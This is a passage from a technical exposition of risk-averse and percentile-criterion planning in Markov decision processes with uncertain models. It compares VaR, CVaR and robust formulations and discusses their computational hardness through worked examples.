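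A small $\beta$ gives approximately the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance, and a very large one gives the worst case. The parameter can't be read directly as a probability, and its effect depends on the units. If the owner recorded the same earnings in units a hundred times larger, $\beta = 0.1$ would favour replacement. Changing the units doesn't affect the ranking under the other four measures.

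Markov's inequality turns the entropic measure into a promised level. For any $\beta$, the return falls to $\mathrm{Ent}_\beta[X] + (\log\delta)/\beta$ or below with probability at most $\delta$. The entropic value-at-risk uses the $\beta$ that makes this bound highest. Moldovan and Abbeel optimize the same quantity, in terms of costs, as a guarantee against bad luck. For "never replace" and $\delta = 0.1$, the entropic value-at-risk is about 36.6, a valid 90% level but lower than the exact 39.5. CVaR is also a valid level because it never exceeds VaR, so a planner who maximizes CVaR can promise that value as a conservative guarantee.

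These choices of $\phi$ differ in computational difficulty as well as in attitude to risk. Of the five, only the worst-case choice permits ordinary dynamic programming when the model is static.

### What a quantile leaves out

The main objection to VaR is that it ignores how far returns can fall below the promised level. Suppose a plant can run with or without regular safety inspections. Inspections make a difference only if the equipment has a hidden defect, and the posterior probability of a defect is 5%.

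| Policy | Return without defect (95%) | Return with defect (5%) | 5% level | Posterior mean | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 60 | 50 | 60 | 59.5 | 50 |
| Don't inspect | 60 | −400 | 60 | 37 | −400 |

Both policies have a 5% quantile of 60, so they tie under the percentile criterion. If inspections cost 1 more, a planner using the criterion would drop them, giving up protection against a loss of about 450 to save 1. A risk-neutral planner would keep the inspections because they raise the mean by more than 20. Here the percentile criterion, which people adopt out of caution, leads to a riskier choice than maximizing the posterior mean.

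Moldovan and Abbeel warn that optimizing percentiles directly can lead to counterintuitive policies. Their warning is about luck, but the plant example shows that the same thing can happen with models. If the models whose returns fall below the promised level have a total probability of at most $\delta$, the criterion gives the planner no reason to limit losses under those models. Xu and Mannor's agent, who takes a losing gamble when behind, has a similar incentive.

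VaR also handles combined risks badly. *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (Chen and Bowling, 2012) points out that VaR violates subadditivity, the condition that the risk of a combined portfolio be no larger than the sum of the risks of its parts. Suppose two plants each return 50, but each has an independent 4% posterior probability of returning −50 instead. The 5% level of each plant's return is 50. The probability that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the 5% level of their total is 0 instead of 100. Two managers could each meet the criterion and still leave the company with a total far below the sum of their promises. Under CVaR, each plant has a value of −30, but their total has a value of −3.2 because both plants are unlikely to fail together.

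How often these problems arise depends on the posterior. If the returns of all policies were normally distributed across models, the 5% VaR would be 1.64 standard deviations below the mean and the 5% CVaR 2.06 below it. Maximizing the 5% CVaR would then be equivalent to maximizing the VaR at a $\delta$ of about 2%. VaR and CVaR disagree more seriously when policies have tails of different shapes, which is often the case for planners who want to avoid disasters. In the plant example, a rare defect separates one group of models from the rest.

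Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, object that the percentile criterion also ignores mean performance. A policy with a 5% level of 30 and a mean of 31 beats one with a level of 29.9 and a mean of 80. Their soft-robust criterion uses risk measures to balance the two concerns. A simple objective of this kind is a weighted average,

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta[X], \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

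In the workshop, "never replace" becomes the better policy once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.11. The planner must now choose $\lambda$ as well as $\delta$, and the weighted average is no longer a level that the return will reach with a stated probability. Lobo and colleagues prove that their criterion is NP-hard to optimize, so an efficient exact algorithm probably doesn't exist. In their experiments, approximate algorithms for it produced much less conservative policies than existing approximate methods for the percentile criterion. Some of the existing methods' conservatism may come from their approximations rather than from the percentile criterion.

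### Weighting all the percentiles

Chen and Bowling generalize the percentile criterion by letting the planner decide how much each percentile counts. Let $q_\pi(\eta)$ be the $\eta$-quantile of the return of policy $\pi$ over the posterior. For a chosen measure $\mu$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \int_0^1 q_\pi(\eta)\, d\mu(\eta).$$

Putting all the weight at $\delta$ gives the percentile criterion, and putting it all at 0 gives the worst case. Equal weight on every percentile gives the posterior mean, while equal weight on those up to $\delta$, and none above, gives CVaR. (The constraint printed in the paper has a probability of $\eta$ where its examples require $1-\eta$.)

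For a fixed horizon, Chen and Bowling prove that a planner can approximate the best policy in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions if $\mu$ has a sufficiently regular density that never increases with $\eta$, so that a worse percentile counts at least as much as a better one. The mean, CVaR and the worst case satisfy this ordering. A single positive percentile (VaR) doesn't, because it gives no weight to anything worse, so their result doesn't cover it. The same feature makes VaR objectionable as an attitude to risk. They conjecture that some form of the condition is also necessary.

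The "k-of-N" measures make this practical. The planner draws $N$ models from the posterior and evaluates the policy by its average return over the $k$ worst. Chen and Bowling treat this as a game in which an adversary picks the $k$ worst models for the policy, chance draws one of them, and the planner acts without knowing which was drawn. The planner's equilibrium policy maximizes the k-of-N measure. Their algorithm approaches the equilibrium by repeatedly sampling $N$ models, evaluating the current policy on them, drawing one of the $k$ worst, and shifting the policy towards actions that would have done better in that model. The algorithm needs only samples of models from the posterior, so the posterior can have any form.

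The ratio $k/N$ roughly determines which percentiles get most of the weight, and a larger $N$ makes the cutoff sharper. The 1-of-5 measure places 67% of its weight on the lowest fifth of percentiles, compared with 89% for the 10-of-50 measure. As $N$ grows with the ratio fixed at 1/5, the measure approaches CVaR, which places all its weight on that fifth.

Chen and Bowling tested these measures on a simplified diabetes problem with nine states that combine blood glucose and meal size, three actions, and three insulin injections a day. They evaluated the policies on more than 10,000 sampled models. The policy that was optimal for the average model did worse at almost every percentile than the 1-of-1 policy, which maximizes the posterior mean return. The 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 policies also did better than the average-model policy on unfavourable models. Compared with the 1-of-5 policy, the 10-of-50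 policy had slightly higher returns in the lowest fifth of percentiles but lower returns at the high percentiles.

The distribution over models in this experiment partly represents differences between patients, since a random factor simulates their sensitivity to insulin. When the distribution describes a population, the worst 5% of models are 5% of the patients, and more data won't make them disappear. Ignoring how badly they do is much harder to justify than ignoring the worst 5% of a posterior over one unknown model, since those models are probably false.

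When transitions are uncertain, however, the policy may need to depend on the whole history, and the running time grows exponentially with the horizon. Chen and Bowling therefore recommend the method for problems such as medical treatment plans with two or three decisions. Two later papers use it in other settings. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) applies k-of-N measures to designing small tests for comparing policies. *Learning to Be Cautious* combines the algorithm with an ensemble of neural networks that represents epistemic uncertainty, on tasks that include a simple driving problem.

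### The case for a quantile

People who did not design the policy can interpret VaR directly. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz cite its clear interpretation and its fit with service-level requirements. For their relief agency, the objective is the smallest budget that covers the expected total cost with a chosen probability, a figure an agency can put in a funding request. CVaR instead averages the same cost over the most expensive cases, and it is harder to explain what a budget of that size guarantees.

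Sometimes the depth of a shortfall doesn't matter. Xu and Mannor give the example of a driver on the way to the airport, who cares much more about catching the plane than about the expected travel time. Similarly, if a regulator closes every clinic whose results fall below a threshold, a clinic's planner may be right to focus on the probability of staying above it. The patients have different interests, so the choice of risk measure depends partly on whose losses it is meant to represent.

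VaR is also less sensitive to badly estimated tails. If the loss from a hidden defect at the uninspected plant were 4,000 instead of 400, the 5% CVaR would fall from −400 to −4,000, while the VaR would stay at 60. With little data, the prior strongly influences the estimate of the far tail, and a planner may not want the choice of policy to depend on it. Sampling error is a weaker reason to prefer VaR, because the difference is large only when the tail is heavy. With 1,000 sampled models and normally distributed returns, the standard error of the 5% VaR is about 0.067 standard deviations of the return, compared with 0.078 for CVaR.

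VaR is insensitive to the size of the losses in the tail but can be very sensitive to their probability. If the posterior probability of a defect were 5.1% instead of 5%, the uninspected plant's 5% level would drop from 60 to −400, while its CVaR would stay at −400. The planner can detect such a jump by calculating the level for several values of $\delta$. The planner can also maximize VaR and then compute the CVaR of the chosen policy from the same posterior samples. For the uninspected plant, a CVaR of −400 would be reason enough to look for another policy.

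## Uncertain rewards: a case that can be solved exactly

If returns are normally distributed across models, VaR is the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and most of the objections to it no longer apply. Every policy's returns are distributed this way when the planner knows the transition probabilities and has a normal posterior over the rewards. Delage and Mannor showed that the planner can then optimize the percentile criterion exactly and efficiently.

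Uncertain rewards with known transitions are studied less often than known rewards with uncertain transitions, but they do occur. A factory manager may know how fast the machines age without knowing what repairs will cost. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, give the example of imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. With only a few demonstrations, the agent may infer the wrong reward function.

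### Discounted visits

The derivation describes a policy by how often it leads to each state-action pair. The discounted occupancy of a pair is

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr[s_t = s,\, a_t = a].$$

A visit $t$ weeks from now counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit, so the occupancies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in the workshop. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding the products gives the return:

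$$\rho = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, x(s,a) = r^\top x.$$

The return is therefore linear in $x$. It isn't linear in the policy's action probabilities, because an action also affects which states come later.

Not every vector $x$ describes a possible policy. The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability $d(s')$ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other visits:

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s', \qquad x \ge 0.$$

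These are the flow constraints. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, use a standard result that every $x$ satisfying them is the occupancy of some stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state. To read off the policy, the planner divides each occupancy by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

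If the total is zero, the process never visits the state and any action will do.

Policies that remember past states and actions produce no additional occupancies, so they cannot improve the guaranteed level. A policy that also observed the rewards could learn from them during deployment, but this problem excludes such policies.

### From the chance constraint to a cone program

Let the rewards have a normal posterior with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is normal, so the return $r^\top x$ has mean $\mu^\top x$ and variance $x^\top \Sigma x$. With $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function, the probability of reaching a level $y$ is

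$$\Pr[r^\top x \ge y] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top x - y}{\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}}\right).$$

This is at least $1-\delta$ exactly when the fraction is at least $z_{1-\delta}$, the $(1-\delta)$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. Solving for the highest such $y$ and then choosing the best $x$ gives

$$\max_{x}\; \mu^\top x - z_{1-\delta}\, \big\lVert \Sigma^{1/2} x \big\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to the flow constraints.}$$

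The norm is the standard deviation of the return. At $\delta = 0.5$ the multiplier $z_{1-\delta}$ is zero, and the problem reduces to ordinary planning with the posterior mean rewards. At $\delta = 0.05$ the multiplier is about 1.64.

To put the problem in standard form, the planner adds a variable $t$, maximizes $\mu^\top x - z_{1-\delta}\,t$, and requires $\lVert \Sigma^{1/2} x \rVert_2 \le t$. The points that satisfy such an inequality form a second-order cone, and a problem with a linear objective and only linear and second-order cone constraints is a second-order cone program. Such programs are convex, so any local optimum is global, and commercial solvers solve them efficiently.

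For $\delta$ above 0.5, the multiplier is negative, so the objective increases with the standard deviation. The problem is then to maximize a convex function. Some deterministic policy is optimal, but the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and good local solutions may be far from the best one.

Suppose the workshop's owner starts with a good machine and knows that $p = 0.2$ and that a replacement costs 20. The mean weekly earnings of a good machine have posterior mean 10 and standard deviation 1, as calculated earlier. Suppose also that those of a worn machine have posterior mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and that the errors in the two estimates are independent.

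| Weekly chance of replacing a worn machine | Good weeks | Worn weeks, machine kept | Replacement weeks | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.47 | 0 | 1.53 | 54.2 | 8.5 | 40.3 |
| 0% | 3.57 | 6.43 | 0 | 48.6 | 4.8 | 40.7 |
| 12% | 5.37 | 4.07 | 0.56 | 50.6 | 5.7 | 41.2 |

The three columns of weeks are discounted occupancies. Replacing every worn machine has the highest mean, but the return depends heavily on a single estimate, the earnings of a good machine. Never replacing does slightly better at the 5% level. The cone program's solution does better still at that level by replacing a worn machine with a probability of about 12% each week.

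### Why the best policy may randomize

In an ordinary MDP, a planner never needs to randomize, because a linear objective over the flow constraints always has an optimum at a deterministic policy. Adding the standard deviation term can make randomizing better. The simplest example is a one-step problem with two actions whose reward estimates are independent, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. At $\delta = 0.05$, either action alone guarantees $1 - 1.64 \cdot 0.5 \approx 0.18$. If the planner picks each with probability one half, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation drops to $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$ and the guaranteed level rises to about 0.42.

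This is diversification, as with a portfolio of shares, except that the risk comes from errors in the estimates. One action may be worse than the planner thinks, but both are unlikely to be much worse at the same time. The benefit shrinks as the errors become more correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, an even mix guarantees only 0.22, and with perfect correlation it guarantees no more than either action alone. Two estimates that rely on the same accounting assumption could easily be correlated this strongly.

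The criterion can also give weight to an action that looks clearly worse. If the second action's mean were 0.5 instead of 1, the best mix would still use it about 26% of the time, which would raise the guaranteed level from 0.18 to 0.22. With independent errors, the second action gets some weight whenever its estimated mean is above the level the first action guarantees on its own. This is because a small share of the second action reduces the mean by less than it reduces the amount subtracted for risk.

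Whether this protection helps depends on how often the planner applies the policy. If the planner decides only once, they take one action and bear its whole error, so the expected reward of the chosen action still has a 5% level of 0.18. The criterion assigns the mix 0.42 because it averages over the coin flip. This is reasonable for a company with a thousand customers, since about half of them get each action, although the company could equally well divide them into two groups without a coin. For a single decision, 0.42 is misleading. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann examined when a random decision can reduce risk in a 2019 article.

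The percentile solution also depends on the starting state, whereas in an ordinary MDP the same policy is optimal wherever the process starts. If the owner starts with a worn machine instead of a good one, the best weekly replacement probability rises from 12% to about 29%. Both probabilities apply to a worn machine under the same posterior, but the weeks already planned differ, so the owner has different errors to diversify against. An owner who starts with a good machine, waits until it wears out and then solves the problem again will therefore want to abandon the original plan. The cone program finds the best policy to commit to at the outset. The usual kind of Bellman equation cannot produce this policy, because the standard deviation of a total is not the sum of the standard deviations for each state.

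### Rewards that are not normal

The derivation uses only one property of the normal distribution, that every weighted sum of the rewards has the same shape apart from its mean and scale. Nguyen and colleagues note that it therefore extends to all elliptically symmetric distributions. If all rewards share one unknown noise variance, for example, the usual posterior is a multivariate Student's $t$ distribution, which belongs to this family. The only change is the multiplier, which rises from 1.64 to 2.13 at $\delta = 0.05$ with four degrees of freedom. If each reward has its own unknown noise variance, the posterior generally falls outside the family and the cone program is only an approximation.

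Delage and Mannor proved that for general reward distributions the problem is NP-hard even when the planner knows the transitions. The two plants from the previous section, treated as two actions, illustrate the difficulty. Either action alone has a 5% level of 50, but diversifying evenly between them lowers the level to 0, because the chance that at least one plant fails is above 5%. As the planner shifts weight from one action to the other, the level drops steadily from 50 to 0 and then climbs back to 50, so the objective has two separate peaks.

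Larger problems can have many peaks. Suppose the posterior consists of 100 equally likely reward vectors and $\delta = 0.05$. The planner may ignore five of them and must guarantee the level under the other 95. Once the planner has chosen the five, finding the best policy is an easy linear program, but there are more than 75 million ways to choose them.

### Guarding against the wrong reward distribution

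A planner who doubts the normal assumption but has no distribution to replace it can use a distributionally robust version of the problem, which requires the level to hold with probability $1-\delta$ under every reward distribution in a set. The result is still a guaranteed level, whereas Xu and Mannor's nested sets lead to a pessimistic mean.

One choice is the set of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. Nguyen and colleagues show that the problem keeps the same form, with the normal multiplier replaced by

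$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}.$$

At $\delta = 0.05$ the multiplier is 4.36. The least favourable distribution has only two outcomes, one 4.36 standard deviations below the mean with probability 5% and the other 0.23 above it with probability 95%. Few posteriors look like that, and protecting against it lowers the guarantee considerably. In the workshop, the owner never replaces a worn machine and can promise only 27.6, compared with 41.2 under the normal assumption. If the mean is also uncertain and the covariance is known only up to a bound, the multiplier is even larger.

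The planner can instead consider distributions close to a reference distribution, with closeness measured by a divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcomes. When the reference distribution is normal, the planner can protect against all distributions within a given divergence by using a smaller $\delta$. For example, a planner who wants 95% certainty and allows a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 should plan as if the rewards were exactly normal and $\delta$ were 0.025. The effect of a given limit depends on the divergence used. With variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two densities, a limit of 0.01 has little effect. A limit of 0.1 lets an adversary move 5% of the probability to arbitrarily bad rewards, so no finite level is safe at $\delta = 0.05$.

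The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. It accounts for how far apart outcomes are, so it treats a slightly lower reward differently from a catastrophic one. For this reason, Ruan and colleagues prefer Wasserstein sets to divergence sets, which may contain distributions that are too extreme. They also prefer them to moment sets when there are too few samples to estimate the moments reliably.

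| Assumption about the rewards | Multiplier at $\delta = 0.05$ | Problem to solve | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.64 | Cone program | Yes |
| Within variation distance 0.01 of normal | 1.70 | Cone program | Yes |
| Within Kullback–Leibler divergence 0.01 of normal | 1.96 | Cone program | Yes |
| Any shape, known mean and covariance | 4.36 | Cone program | Yes |
| Nonnegative, known mean and covariance | None | Copositive program | Yes, but hard to solve |
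| Near a sample in Wasserstein distance | None | Mixed-integer cone program | No |
| Nonnegative and near a sample in Wasserstein distance | None | Biconvex program | No |

The Wasserstein problem needs integer variables for the same reason that the hardness result holds. The solver must decide, for each sampled reward vector, whether to count it among those allowed to fall below the level, so 1,000 samples need 1,000 yes-or-no variables. Knowing that rewards cannot be negative rules out some bad distributions, which should help the planner, but it makes the computation harder. The resulting copositive program requires a matrix to give nonnegative values for all nonnegative vectors. This is difficult to check, so solvers usually replace it with a stricter condition that is easier to check.

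Nguyen and colleagues compared these versions on a machine-replacement problem based on one of Delage and Mannor's. A machine passes through ten states as it ages, and in each state the owner decides whether to repair it. The mean profit is about 20 without a repair and 10 with one. In the last state, the mean profit without a repair drops to 14.1, and profits are much more uncertain. The discount factor is 0.85 and $\delta$ is 0.1.

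Under the normal assumption, the best policy never repairs in the first nine states and repairs with probability 0.9 in the tenth. The robust versions differ mainly in the ninth state, where the probability of repair is between 0.05 and 0.28 for four divergence sets of radius 0.01 and about 0.6 for the moment sets. With a Wasserstein set around 1,000 samples, it is 0.02. Repairing in the ninth state costs money but usually keeps the machine out of the tenth, where the estimates are least certain.

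The differences largely reflect how much protection each set provides. At $\delta = 0.1$ the normal multiplier is 1.28, the divergence sets raise it to between 1.31 and 1.66, and the moment set with known mean and covariance raises it to 3. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the distance-based sets give better policies than the moment sets, but they report the policies and computing times without the returns, so their results don't show which policy performs better. They solved problems with up to 10,000 states, and the versions with nonnegative rewards took longer than the others.

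For the percentile criterion, any of these sets must be built around the posterior over mean rewards. Suppose the workshop owner instead built a Wasserstein set around 20 weekly earnings figures. Those figures would have a standard deviation of about 5, compared with 1 for the posterior, and the resulting policy would guard against ordinary weekly fluctuations as though they were permanent errors in the model.

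### Weighting the mean and the percentile

A planner may also want to protect the mean against errors in the reward distribution. For a Wasserstein set of radius $\theta$, Ruan and colleagues show that the worst mean return is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^\top x] - \theta\,\lVert x \rVert_*,$$

where the expectation uses the reference distribution. If the planner measures distances between reward vectors in the ordinary Euclidean way, $\lVert x \rVert_*$ is the ordinary length of $x$. The adversary's best move is to shift every reward vector by $\theta$ in the direction that hurts the policy most, which lowers the return by $\theta$ times that length. Concentrated occupancies have a greater length than spread-out ones with the same total. In the two-action example with $\theta = 0.5$, either action alone has a worst mean of 0.5, while the even mix has one of 0.65. Randomization thus helps even when the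 planner cares only about the mean.

Ruan and colleagues prove that adding a Wasserstein set to the percentile criterion is equivalent to solving the original problem at an adjusted risk level, much as with divergence sets. Their return-risk model maximizes a weighted average of the mean and the VaR, both protected against the worst distribution in the set. When the reference distribution is normal, each term is a mean minus a norm, so the weighted average is still concave and the problem remains tractable. This addresses the earlier objection that the percentile criterion ignores mean performance, but the planner has to choose the weight and the set's radius in addition to $\delta$.

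In simulated and empirical tests, Ruan and colleagues compared the return-risk model with each of its two components alone, with a robust MDP, and with BROIL, an imitation learning method that also balances average and poor performance. The return-risk model did best on the mean and on the VaR at 5%, 10% and 15%. Part of this advantage is expected because the two components are special cases of the model, so a well-chosen weight should do at least as well as either. The comparisons with the robust MDP and BROIL are better evidence for the model.

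They also tested their choice of VaR over CVaR in a one-step problem with heavy-tailed rewards. One of two actions was better by a fixed amount, and the planner had to identify it by estimating the risk measure from 1,000 reward samples per action. As the tails became heavier, the planner chose correctly much more often with VaR than with CVaR, even though the gap between the actions was larger in the CVaR test.

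The return-risk model can also account for uncertain transitions, but only if the planner restricts the search to deterministic policies and solves a mixed-integer cone program. When transitions are uncertain, a policy's occupancy $x$ varies from model to model, and the return generally isn't normally distributed even if every reward is.

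## Why uncertain transitions make the problem hard

When the planner knows the transitions, a single vector of discounted visits describes each policy, and the return is linear in that vector. Uncertain transitions make the best policy hard to compute because the same policy produces different visits under different models. The percentile criterion also has no Bellman equation, because quantiles cannot be computed one step at a time as expected values can in an ordinary MDP.

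### One policy for every model

For a starting distribution $d$, the return under a model $P$ is $d^\top (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$. The policy enters the matrix $P_\pi$, because each row is an average of the transition rows for the available actions, weighted by the action probabilities. The inverse turns the return into a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities. Occupancies remove this nonlinearity when there is one known model. With several possible models $P_1, P_2, \dots$, the planner needs an occupancy vector $x_k$ for each one, and all of them must describe the same policy:

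$$x_k(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{a'} x_k(s,a') \quad \text{for every model } k.$$

The right-hand side multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex. Without this constraint, the planner could solve each model separately, but that would produce a different policy for each model, and the planner has to act before knowing which model is true.

A small example shows what can go wrong. A process has two stages, and at each the planner chooses action L or R. Under model A, L is the right action at both stages, while under model B it is R. A wrong action ends the process with nothing, and passing both stages earns 1. The posterior gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. If the planner chooses L with probability $a$ at the first stage and $b$ at the second, the mean return is

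$$0.6\,ab + 0.4\,(1-a)(1-b).$$

Always choosing L is best and earns 0.6 on average. Always choosing R earns 0.4, but any small change to that policy lowers the return, and switching to L at only one stage earns 0. A search that improves the policy in small steps, or one state at a time, therefore stops at 0.4. Choosing each action with probability one half earns 0.25, less than either pure policy, so the objective is not concave.

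With a quantile, as with uncertain rewards, the planner has to choose which models to disregard as well as a policy. At $\delta = 0.1$ the level has to hold under both models, and the best that these policies can guarantee is 0.25, with $a = b = 0.5$. At $\delta = 0.4$ the planner can disregard model B, always choose L and guarantee a level of 1.

### What the hardness results cover

Delage and Mannor proved that the percentile problem is NP-hard for general distributions over the parameters. Such a proof uses a reduction, which translates every instance of a known hard problem into a percentile problem. A fast exact method for all percentile problems would therefore also solve the known hard problem quickly.

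Replacing the quantile (VaR) with the posterior mean would not make the general problem easy. Yann Le Tallec proved in 2007 that maximizing the average return over just two equally likely models is NP-hard, as Benyamine and colleagues recount. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* identifies the combinatorial choice of a policy as the main challenge, whatever the risk measure. An ordinary MDP also has exponentially many deterministic policies, but the Bellman equation lets the planner choose the action in each state separately. With two models, the best action in one state can depend on the actions chosen elsewhere, as in the two-stage example.

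Worst-case planning is also hard, even with only two possible models. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) constructs finite-horizon problems with two possible sets of transition probabilities in which finding the best non-randomized policy is NP-hard. When the planner may randomize, the objective in such problems can have strict local optima that are not global optima. Robust planning is tractable only for ambiguity sets with more structure, such as rectangular ones.

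NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances as problems grow, so particular cases can still be solved exactly, including the workshop, which has only one unknown probability. Hardness for general distributions also doesn't show how hard the problem is for a particular family, such as independent Dirichlet posteriors with plenty of data.

For a modest number of states and models, the planner can use integer programming. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, describe a formulation for maximizing a weighted average of returns over a finite horizon. It has a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state and period, and a separate set of state values for each model. A large constant switches off the Bellman inequality for every action that the policy does not take:

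$$v_t^k(s) \le r_t^k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_t^k(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}^k(s') + M\,\big(1 - \pi_t(a \mid s)\big).$$

When $\pi_t(a \mid s) = 1$, the last term is zero, so the value in model $k$ cannot exceed what action $a$ yields in that model. A large enough $M$ ensures that the inequality has no effect when $\pi_t(a \mid s) = 0$, but it also slows the solver down. Solvers compute bounds by letting the binary variables be fractions, and with a large $M$ a fractional policy hardly restricts the values, so the bounds are loose.

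Steimle and colleagues therefore designed a branch-and-bound method that searches over policies directly and uses the fact that each model is easy to solve alone. To bound the returns of a partly specified policy, the method finds the best actions for the remaining states separately in each model. Allowing the actions to differ between models can only raise the returns, so this gives an upper bound. In tests based on machine maintenance, the method significantly outperformed the integer programs. The computing time and the benefit of considering all the models both tended to increase with the variation among them. When the models were similar, planning for the average parameters was often nearly optimal.

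### Quantiles do not compose

The Bellman equation fails for the percentile criterion even when there is only one policy to evaluate, so faster solvers would not restore it. Suppose a task requires two steps, which succeed with unknown probabilities $X$ and $Y$. Under the posterior, $X$ and $Y$ are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. Completing both steps earns 1 and there is no discounting, so the expected return under a given model is $XY$.

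A planner working backwards would first compute the $\delta$-quantile of the value after the first step, which is the quantile of $Y$, namely $\delta$. Treating that number as the value of reaching the second step, the planner would then take the $\delta$-quantile of $\delta X$, which is $\delta^2$. The true distribution of the return is

$$\Pr[XY \le t] = t + \int_t^1 \frac{t}{x}\,dx = t\,(1 - \ln t), \qquad 0 < t \le 1.$$

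The first term covers values of $X$ below $t$, for which the product is below $t$ whatever $Y$ is. If $X$ takes a larger value $x$, the product is at most $t$ only when $Y$ is at most $t/x$.

| $\delta$ | True quantile of $XY$ | Stepwise product | Probability that the return is below the stepwise product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 16.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.132 | 0.160 | 45.3% |

The stepwise answer is too low at $\delta = 0.2$ and too high at $\delta = 0.4$, where the return falls short of it with probability 45% rather than the allowed 40%. The two answers agree at $\delta \approx 0.285$.

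The error can go either way. If both probabilities are below their $\delta$-quantiles, which happens with probability only $\delta^2$, the return is certainly below $\delta^2$. But one low probability can be enough to put the return below $\delta^2$, and at least one is low with probability $1 - (1-\delta)^2$. The failure probability therefore lies between these two values, or between 4% and 36% when $\delta = 0.2$. A longer chain makes the error worse. With ten steps and $\delta = 0.2$, the stepwise product is about 1/36 of the true quantile.

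No single correction to $\delta$ fixes this. At $\delta = 0.2$, using the 0.224-quantile at each step gives the right answer for the two-step problem but the wrong one for a one-step problem. At $\delta = 0.4$, the two-step problem requires a quantile below $\delta$ at each step, about 0.364.

### One unknown model or a new one each period

The mean is easy to calculate in the two-step problem because the mean of a product of independent variables is the product of their means. Benyamine and colleagues show that this method fails when a process can return to the same state. In their example, the process earns 1 in each period until it ends. After each period it continues with unknown probability $X$, uniform on $[0,1]$, and the discount factor is 0.5.

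If the model is static, the same $X$ applies in every period, so the return is $1/(1 - 0.5X)$ and its posterior mean is $2\ln 2 \approx 1.386$. If the model is resampled, each period has an independent $X$, and the mean return solves $v = 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5\,v$, giving $4/3 \approx 1.333$. The static mean is higher because a process that has continued once probably has a high $X$ and is therefore more likely to continue again. For example, the average probability of continuing twice to reach the third period is $\mathbb{E}[X^2] = 1/3$ with one fixed $X$, compared with $1/4$ for two independent draws. A Bellman equation based on the average $X$ ignores the evidence that continuing gives about $X$.

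The return increases with $X$, so its 0.2-quantile is the return at $X = 0.2$. The stepwise calculation gives the same number, so it computes the quantile correctly in this problem.

| Risk measure | Two steps: whole return | Two steps: stepwise | Loop, static: whole return | Loop: stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2-quantile | 0.050 | 0.040 | 1.111 | 1.111 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 1.333 |
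| Best case | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Only the worst case and the best case pass both tests. The lowest value of a product of independent nonnegative variables is the product of their lowest values, and the least favourable $X$ is the same on every visit.

Resampling makes the mean easy to optimize, because the planner can replace the uncertain transition probabilities with their posterior means and solve an ordinary MDP. But it also assumes that the probabilities keep changing. If the workshop's wear probability changed independently every week, good and bad weeks would partly cancel, and uncertainty about it would be much like ordinary luck, which the percentile criterion is not meant to guard against. Benyamine and colleagues list the percentile problem as NP-hard with or without resampling.

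### Which risk measures have a Bellman equation

Benyamine and colleagues prove that the pattern in the table is general. Let $\phi$ be a risk measure, and let $v^{\pi,\tilde P}(s)$ be the return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$ and the uncertain model. The risk-adjusted value of the policy, and the Bellman operator that should reproduce it, are

$$V^\pi(s) = \phi\big[v^{\pi,\tilde P}(s)\big], \qquad T^\pi v(s) = \phi\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big)\Big].$$

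On the left, $\phi$ applies once to the whole return, while on the right it applies to a single step, with fixed numbers for the successors' values. There are two conditions $\phi$ might satisfy.

- Policy evaluation: $V^\pi = T^\pi V^\pi$ for every stationary policy $\pi$.
- Policy optimization: $V^* = T^* V^*$, where $V^*(s)$ is the highest risk-adjusted value that any policy can reach from $s$, including policies that use the whole history, and $T^* v(s)$ is the maximum of $T^\pi v(s)$ over stationary policies.

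Each condition must hold for every finite discounted MDP in which the transition probabilities of different states are independent and the set of possible models is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. These restrictions make the conditions easier for $\phi$ to satisfy, because the conditions have to hold for fewer MDPs. Without the restrictions, even the worst-case criterion could fail to satisfy the conditions.

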